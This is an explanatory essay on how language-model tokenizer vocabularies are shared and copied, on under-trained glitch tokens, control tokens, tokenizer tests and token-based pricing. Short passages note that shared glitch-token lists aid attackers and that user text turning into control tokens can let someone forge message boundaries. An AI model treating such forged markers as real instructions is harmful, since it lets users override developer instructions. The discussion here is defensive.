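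## Vocabularies that model makers already share, and what a standard could fix

Vocabularies have spread because developers copy them, without the years of negotiation between companies and countries that went into Unicode. The developers of GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 reused GPT-2's vocabulary unchanged. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 entries to cl100k, the list of about 100,000 entries that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Alibaba added about 50,000 entries to the same list for its Qwen models. Churchill and Skiena note that OLMo 2's vocabulary is also based on cl100k.

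In *Qtok*, Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov (2024) found only 13 distinct tokenizers among 58 open models listed on a ranking site in September 2024. Fourteen of the models used the tokenizer from the French company Mistral. The count leaves out 52 proprietary models listed on the same site.

Alqahtani and colleagues call reusing a vocabulary a reasonable default. Reuse saves work and makes it easier to train a small model to imitate a larger one, since the two models' probabilities can be compared token by token. But they complain that developers rarely test whether the old vocabulary suits the new model's languages and subjects.

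### Untrained entries in borrowed vocabularies

A developer who copies a vocabulary usually trains the model on different text than the merges were learned from, and this mismatch is a major source of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo ran their repetition test on several models with the same or closely related vocabularies, so their counts are a natural experiment.

| Vocabulary | Model | Entries tested | Entries failed |
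| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |
| cl100k, slightly modified | StableLM2 12B | 1,997 | 138 |
| cl100k and 28,000 more | Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
| cl100k and 50,000 more | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 |

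The developers of GPT-NeoX and Pythia trained their models on the Pile, the same text collection that produced the tokenizer. OLMo's developers used the tokenizer with other text. Pythia and OLMo make the best pair, because they are about the same size, and OLMo has almost 13 times as many failures. (Land and Bartolo's separate validation run gave 175 for OLMo, not 178.)

Factors other than text also affect these counts. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B also share a vocabulary, but the 2B model fails on 3,161 entries and the 7B model on 800. Size can't explain the gap between Phi-2 and GPT-J, though, because GPT-J is larger and has more failures.

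Qwen failed on 83% of the entries tested, so there are probably more failures outside the shortlist. Some of the failures come from entries Alibaba added to the vocabulary it borrowed, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. Extending a borrowed vocabulary can therefore add new faults to those it already has.

Changing one part of a borrowed tokenizer can also make other parts useless. Stability AI used cl100k for its StableLM2 model but split numbers into single digits. The vocabulary has 1,100 entries for two- and three-digit numbers, which the tokenizer should never produce under the new rule.

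One advantage of shared faults is that outsiders can find them more easily. Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's closed models with strings, such as "$PostalCodesNL", that they knew to try because of results from open models built on cl100k. If every model used one vocabulary, testers and attackers could both work from a single list of suspect tokens. Each model would still need its own test, because a token that is rare in OLMo's training text may be common in another model's.

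### A vocabulary built from Portuguese

Most widely copied vocabularies come from text that is mainly English. Câmara also tested one built from Portuguese text for Tucano, a Brazilian family of open models. He reports that it has a lower token premium than all six other tokenizers for 11 of 13 languages of the global South that use Latin letters, with Swahili and Indonesian the exceptions. The premium for Guarani is 1.61, compared with 2.11 on the best of the six, and the premium for Quechua is 1.21, compared with 1.59. Câmara thinks spelling conventions shared with Portuguese may explain part of the result.

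The premiums don't support his claim that the Portuguese vocabulary is cheaper for these languages. Each premium is relative to the same tokenizer's English count, and a Portuguese vocabulary probably needs many tokens for English. Suppose Tucano needs E times as many tokens for English as o200k does. Guarani text that takes 2.11 tokens on o200k then takes 1.61 × E on Tucano, so Tucano saves tokens only if E is below 1.31.

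The premiums for Portuguese, 0.64 on Tucano and 1.15 on o200k, suggest how large E might be. If the two vocabularies needed the same number of tokens for Portuguese, E would be 1.15 / 0.64 = 1.80, and Guarani would take 37% more tokens on Tucano than on o200k. For Guarani to take fewer, Tucano would have to encode Portuguese in at least 27% fewer tokens than o200k. That might be possible for a specialised vocabulary, but the ratios in the paper aren't enough to confirm it.

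The weakness with other scripts is clearer. Tucano's tokenizer doesn't fall back on bytes, and in some scripts it replaced up to half of the text with an "unknown" token. Câmara had to exclude those results. He also excluded Vietnamese, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, which use Latin letters. The 13 languages are therefore the ones Tucano could represent well enough to count.

Câmara concludes that a vocabulary should come from the languages its users speak, and that no existing vocabulary suits everybody. He founded a company that is developing its own tokenizer, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

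### One vocabulary for every model

The most ambitious standard would give all models the same tokens with the same numbers. *Token-Native Storage* (2026) calls for one so that AI agents can store data as token numbers instead of text, which can save space. In its tests, Hindi text stored as o200k numbers took 39% of the space it takes in UTF-8. With OpenAI's older 50,000-entry vocabulary, the plain numbers took 19% more space than UTF-8. A model with a different vocabulary can't use such a file, so the paper proposes standardizing tokens as ASCII and UTF-8 standardized characters.

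This call and the others discussed below come from researchers. There may also be projects at ISO, the Unicode Consortium, national bodies, or the W3C, ITU and IEEE, which set standards for the web, telecommunications and engineering.

Chelombitko and colleagues suggest starting from "core tokens", which appear in many vocabularies of similar size. The two largest vocabularies they studied, Google's and Cohere's, have about 255,000 entries each and share 149,579 of them. Four vocabularies of 100,000 to 152,000 entries share 53,243 tokens. Some of this overlap comes from copying, since Llama 3 and Qwen both contain cl100k. The same string can have different numbers in two vocabularies, and applying merges in a different order can split the same word differently.

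Researchers can already give matching strings from different tokenizers the same number without anyone's agreement. *TokSuite* (2025) describes a "super vocabulary" that combines the lists of many tokenizers and gives each distinct string one number. Shared tokens can then start with the same embedding in every model, so that later differences between the models are easier to trace to their tokenizers. Altıntaş and Raffel use a similar combined list for their separate language tokenizers. In both cases, each tokenizer still splits text in its own way.

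A shared vocabulary that combined everyone's tokens would need much larger embedding tables. Chelombitko and colleagues' 13 vocabularies together contain about 430,000 distinct tokens. With rows as long as those in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the two embedding tables would hold 2.5 billion parameters, or about 11% of the smaller gpt-oss model, compared with 1.16 billion in the current tables.

A shorter list would save parameters, but its designers would have to choose whose words to leave out. A single vocabulary would mainly benefit people who combine models or store token numbers. Speakers of languages with few entries would need extra tokens, and developers could no longer fit a vocabulary to their own text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the main Chinese developers would all have to agree, and each would have to convert its models or wait for a new generation.

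Storage doesn't require any of this. A file of token numbers could carry a label naming the vocabulary and its version. Software could then decode the numbers into text and re-encode it for another model. Developers would only have to publish their vocabularies and keep old versions available.

### Moving a model to another vocabulary

The case for a single vocabulary also depends on how hard it is to replace one. Alqahtani and colleagues describe how developers who extend a vocabulary sometimes train only the embeddings for the new tokens first, then the rest of the model. One project extended Llama 2's vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 61,000 to support Arabic. Alqahtani and colleagues cite evidence that adding 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen tokens gives a better return than adding many more, but they find no reliable method for choosing them.

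Extending a vocabulary does not necessarily produce an unusual number of bad entries. The Japanese company Rakuten extended a Mistral vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 48,000 and trained the model further. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 under-trained tokens in the extended model (0.14% of its vocabulary), compared with 53 in a Mistral model (0.17%). Replacing a whole vocabulary is harder, but methods like *TokAlign++* now preserve most of a model's performance.

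A developer who needs two open models to share a vocabulary may therefore find it easier to convert one of them than to persuade the whole industry to adopt a common list. Conversion also makes adopting a common list less risky, because a developer who regretted it could switch to another vocabulary. But every conversion requires training, and only the owner of a closed model can convert that model.

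### How far the comparison with Unicode goes

Before Unicode, a Japanese file could turn into nonsense on a foreign computer. Models from different companies don't have this problem because they already exchange ordinary text, which each tokenizer converts for its own model. A common vocabulary would help when software exchanges token numbers or compares models' token probabilities, but most users never do either.

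Space has been limited in both Unicode and token vocabularies, for different reasons. Unicode's designers ran short of numbers and later added more. Since then, a new character has had almost no effect on people who never use it. A new vocabulary entry adds two table rows to every model that includes it, or 5,760 parameters in gpt-oss. That is little for one rare letter, but whole words require many more entries. If 200 languages each got 8,000 entries, as in Altıntaş and Raffel's system, the list would have 1.6 million entries before duplicates were removed. At gpt-oss's row length that comes to 9.2 billion parameters, so a committee could not add tokens as freely as the Unicode Consortium has added ancient scripts.

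Token numbers don't need to be as permanent as Unicode's character numbers. Unicode can't renumber characters because people's files outlast the programs that wrote them. When OpenAI replaced cl100k with o200k in 2024, its customers' documents stayed readable because they were stored as text. Developers who stored token numbers would face the same problem as Unicode, and a file that didn't name its vocabulary would be even harder to interpret than old Korean text, since it could have come from many vocabularies.

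A character also doesn't depend on training data, so khanda ta is a Bengali letter whether or not a company has collected Bengali text. But a token is useful only if it appeared often enough in the model's training data. The OLMo result shows that the same token can work in one model and fail in another, so a standards committee could assign a token a number without being able to guarantee that it works.

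That also changes what people would have to vote on. The Bengali campaigners could support their request with a dictionary and pairs of words, but someone asking for an Amharic merge would need frequency counts, which depend on the text counted. AI companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders couldn't check a company's claim that an entry would waste space. Large companies have most of the votes in Unicode's technical committee, and they would probably have even more influence over a vocabulary, because only they could test it at full scale.

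### Character handling and splitting rules

Developers could instead agree on the steps before the merges. A common rule could convert each accented letter to one standard form, as Altıntaş and Raffel's tokenizers do, and keep a consonant and its vowel sign together. Unicode already defines standard forms and default boundaries between characters, so much of the work is done.

Better rules for splitting text into tokens would help Hindi and Thai speakers, as they did when OpenAI changed its rules for GPT-4o, and encoding accented letters consistently would help Vietnamese speakers. Neither change requires a larger vocabulary.

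But converting characters loses information. Unicode's standard conversion replaces some old Japanese forms with modern ones, and a programmer may need a model to return a file with every byte unchanged. Alqahtani and colleagues mention a much more drastic kind of cleaning, which turns "coöperate" into "cooperate". This is harmless in English, but it would remove the tone marks from Yoruba. A standard would have to distinguish conversions that keep a word's spelling from those that change it, and let programs that need exact copies turn conversion off.

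A standard would also need test examples, because two programs can load the same vocabulary and still behave differently. Land and Bartolo found more than 200 tokens for spaces and line breaks that OLMo's tokenizer no longer produced, although many had apparently occurred in the model's training text. They traced part of the problem to a new version of a popular software library. Both model developers and the maintainers of such libraries would therefore have to agree to the rules.

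Digits are harder to standardize because no way of splitting numbers is best for every task. A standard could let model makers choose their own rule but require them to state it and apply it consistently.

### Control tokens

Models differ widely in the special tokens that mark messages and other structure. Chelombitko and colleagues counted 4 in Pythia, 265 in Llama 3 and 1,549 in AI21's Jamba. Almost all of Jamba's are untrained. Software that runs several models has to insert different markers for each one, and a mistake can merge a user's message with the developer's instructions.

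Shared names for the main functions, such as the start of a message or a tool call, would make that software simpler. The token numbers could differ between models, as long as each developer published a table linking names to numbers. Developers of open models and of the programs that run them would need to agree on the names. Most of the extra work would fall on developers who have already trained models on their own formats, but they could wait to adopt the names until their next generation of models.

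Models that share a marker could still treat it differently. OpenAI had to train gpt-oss to rank system messages above a user's, and another model might use the same marker without applying that ranking. Security would benefit more from a common rule that text from users never becomes a control token. Land and Bartolo found that some markers that should never have occurred in training text showed signs of having been trained. They suspect that guides and program code mentioned these markers and that tokenizers converted the typed text into actual control tokens.

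### Tests and disclosure

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) offers a common set of tests. Sixteen basic checks examine, for example, whether the tokenizer covers every byte, whether decoding restores the original text and whether the tokenizer can produce every entry in its vocabulary. Each tokenizer gets a pass, a warning or a fail. The check for entries the tokenizer can't produce would have caught more than 1,400 emoji that Cohere had added by hand to its Command R vocabulary but that no text could produce.

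Spam would probably pass the tests. For example, a lottery phrase in o200k consists of valid characters, decodes correctly and appears as a token whenever someone types it. A tester has to read the vocabulary or compare it with the model's training text to find such entries.

TokEval also scores tokenizers on properties such as efficiency and inequality between languages, which it measures with a Gini coefficient. Meister trained models that differed only in their tokenizers to test whether the scores predict model performance. Some measures of how evenly and predictably a tokenizer uses its tokens correlated with how well models predicted text, with correlations of up to 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. Other measures, such as how tokenizers handle digits and line breaks, correlated with accuracy on tasks.

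These scores are useful for spotting problems but risky as targets. Meister cites work in which researchers built tokenizers that raised one popular efficiency score as far as they liked while the resulting models got worse. A score can also contain a disputed judgement. TokEval's digit score treats groups of three from the right as ideal. In a six-digit number, that means one cut. A tokenizer that uses single digits makes five cuts, of which one is correct, so it has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1. The combined score is

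F₁ = 2 × (1/5 × 1) / (1/5 + 1) = 0.33

although single digits may well be the better choice for short sums. It would be safer to standardize the measurements and publish the results than to set a pass mark for each score.

Alqahtani and colleagues want developers to publish the tokenizer, the reasons for its design, its known limitations, and figures such as the number of tokens per thousand characters in each language. Their paper argues for this without new experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has found tests that need little compute and reliably predict how a large model will perform. Disclosure is useful even without such tests. For example, because OpenAI had published o200k, a student could find its spam phrases within a day.

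That example also shows why a company might refuse to publish its vocabulary, since doing so can embarrass the company and give competitors hints about its data. Câmara proposes that buyers count the tokens for the same text in English and in their own language, and Anthropic offers a service that counts tokens before a customer pays for a request. Such counts reveal the premium without revealing the vocabulary. None of this requires a committee, since a large customer such as a government could make disclosure a condition of its contracts.

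### Charging by the character

Because customers are billed by the token, a tokenizer change can raise their costs even if the price per token stays the same. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it told customers that the same text could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At the top of that range, the same text costs as much as it would have if Anthropic had kept the old tokenizer and raised its prices to $6.75 and $33.75.

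Anthropic writes that the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text. In its own coding test, the net effect on token use was favourable, and it advised customers to measure the effect on their own traffic. A customer could therefore pay less for a finished program, but up to about a third more when sending long documents and getting short answers.

Claude Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer. According to Anthropic's documentation, it produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's for the same text, and the price per million input tokens fell from $3 to $2. Text that used to be a million tokens is now about 1.3 million and costs about $2.60, so the saving is about 13%, while the listed price fell by 33%. The percentages are the same for output, where the price fell from $15 to $10. The lower price was a temporary discount when the model came out, and Willison pointed out that a return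 to $3 would make the same text about 30% more expensive than with Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives further evidence of the tokenizer change. The instructions that let a model run commands on a computer add 244 tokens to a request on Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but 325 on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If the wording stayed the same, the new tokenizer accounts for this 33% increase. On some cloud platforms Anthropic bills in "Claude Consumption Units" of one cent each, but it calculates them from the token charges, so they don't protect customers when a new tokenizer raises the token count.

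The increase may also differ by language. MCP Directory's *Claude Sonnet 5, Explained* reports that Willison measured about 1.4 times as many tokens for English and almost no change for simplified Chinese. These are second-hand figures from a few documents. If they hold more widely, the token premium for Chinese over English fell by 29%, even though Chinese text takes about as many tokens as before.

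#### Why the number of tokens is hard to trust

Anthropic announced its changes. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) deals with a different problem, a provider that could report more tokens than its model produced. The customer sees only the text of an answer, so if the model writes "the" as one token, the provider could report "t", "h" and "e" and charge for three. The paper proves that charging per token always gives providers an incentive to overreport if any token contains more than one character.

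The reasoning is short. Suppose that the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. To remove the incentive, every sequence that spells the same text must cost the same. One of those sequences consists of single characters, so

price("the") = price("t") + price("h") + price("e")

and the same holds for any other text. The price can then depend only on the characters, and the simplest version charges the same amount for each.

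This proves that an incentive exists, but not that any provider acts on it. Customers who have the tokenizer can also check the count by tokenizing the answer themselves, since models rarely produce unusual splits. Charging by the character lets every customer check the length, but only of text they can see, so a provider that hides its model's reasoning could still misreport how long that reasoning was.

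#### Which unit to choose

A unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer can still favour some languages. OpenRouter sells access to many firms' models, and its *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* describes such a unit, which the company uses to compare traffic before and after a tokenizer change. Four ordinary English characters count as one unit, while every other character counts as a full unit. The table applies this rule to four greetings, before any rounding.

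| Greeting | Characters | Bytes | OpenRouter's units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hello | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| سلام (Arabic) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| नमस्ते (Hindi) | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| ሰላም (Amharic) | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Bytes would be a bad choice for Hindi speakers, because Hindi text is longer relative to English in bytes than in o200k tokens. Counting characters would be fairer across languages, but the contract would have to define a character, since an accented letter can be one code point or several. The provider should therefore convert the text to a standard Unicode form before counting.

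Speakers of languages with high premiums would gain most from a single price per character, and providers would take on the risk. A Santali sentence has about as many characters as its English translation but takes almost 14 times as many tokens on o200k. If costs rose in proportion to tokens, a provider that earned twice its costs on English would recover only about 15% of its costs on Santali. It could build a better tokenizer, raise prices for everyone or stop serving Santali speakers. It could also charge more for each Santali character, which the proof allows, but Santali speakers would then again pay more than English speakers for the same content.

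Any provider could introduce such a price without waiting for the others. Providers already bill for some things in units other than tokens. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per thousand web searches. A more modest rule would keep token prices but require each provider to state what it charges for the same set of sample texts in many languages. Shops similarly show the price per kilogram next to the price of a packet. The providers would have to agree on the texts, or a consumer regulator would have to choose them. Customers could then see how a new tokenizer affected these prices on the day it came out.

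### The case for acting now

A vocabulary can stay in use for years. OpenAI has apparently kept o200k from GPT-4o through GPT-6, so a poor choice in 2024 still affects customers in late 2026. When other companies copy a vocabulary, they bring such choices into their own models without any consultation. People who want better treatment for their language have the most influence before a developer settles on its next vocabulary, just as objections to a Unicode character are most useful before it gets a number.

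The most urgent need is to label stored token numbers with the vocabulary that produced them. If agents write large archives without these labels, later software will have to guess the vocabulary, as programs in Myanmar still have to guess whether text is in Zawgyi or Unicode. A label added from the start takes a few bytes.

The main argument for waiting to set a standard is that the technology may soon change. Models that process bytes directly are already competitive with ordinary ones at moderate sizes, and they need no vocabulary of merged tokens. Researchers still disagree about how to split numbers, and a fairer vocabulary has not reliably improved answers in the languages with the least text. A committee that fixed a token list now could repeat the mistake of Unicode's first designers, who thought 16 bits per character would be enough.

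That argument is strong against a common vocabulary and fairly strong against detailed splitting rules, but it hardly applies to the other proposals. A company that switched to a byte model would still have to handle two encodings of the same accented letter, keep users from forging message boundaries and tell customers what a page of Amharic costs.
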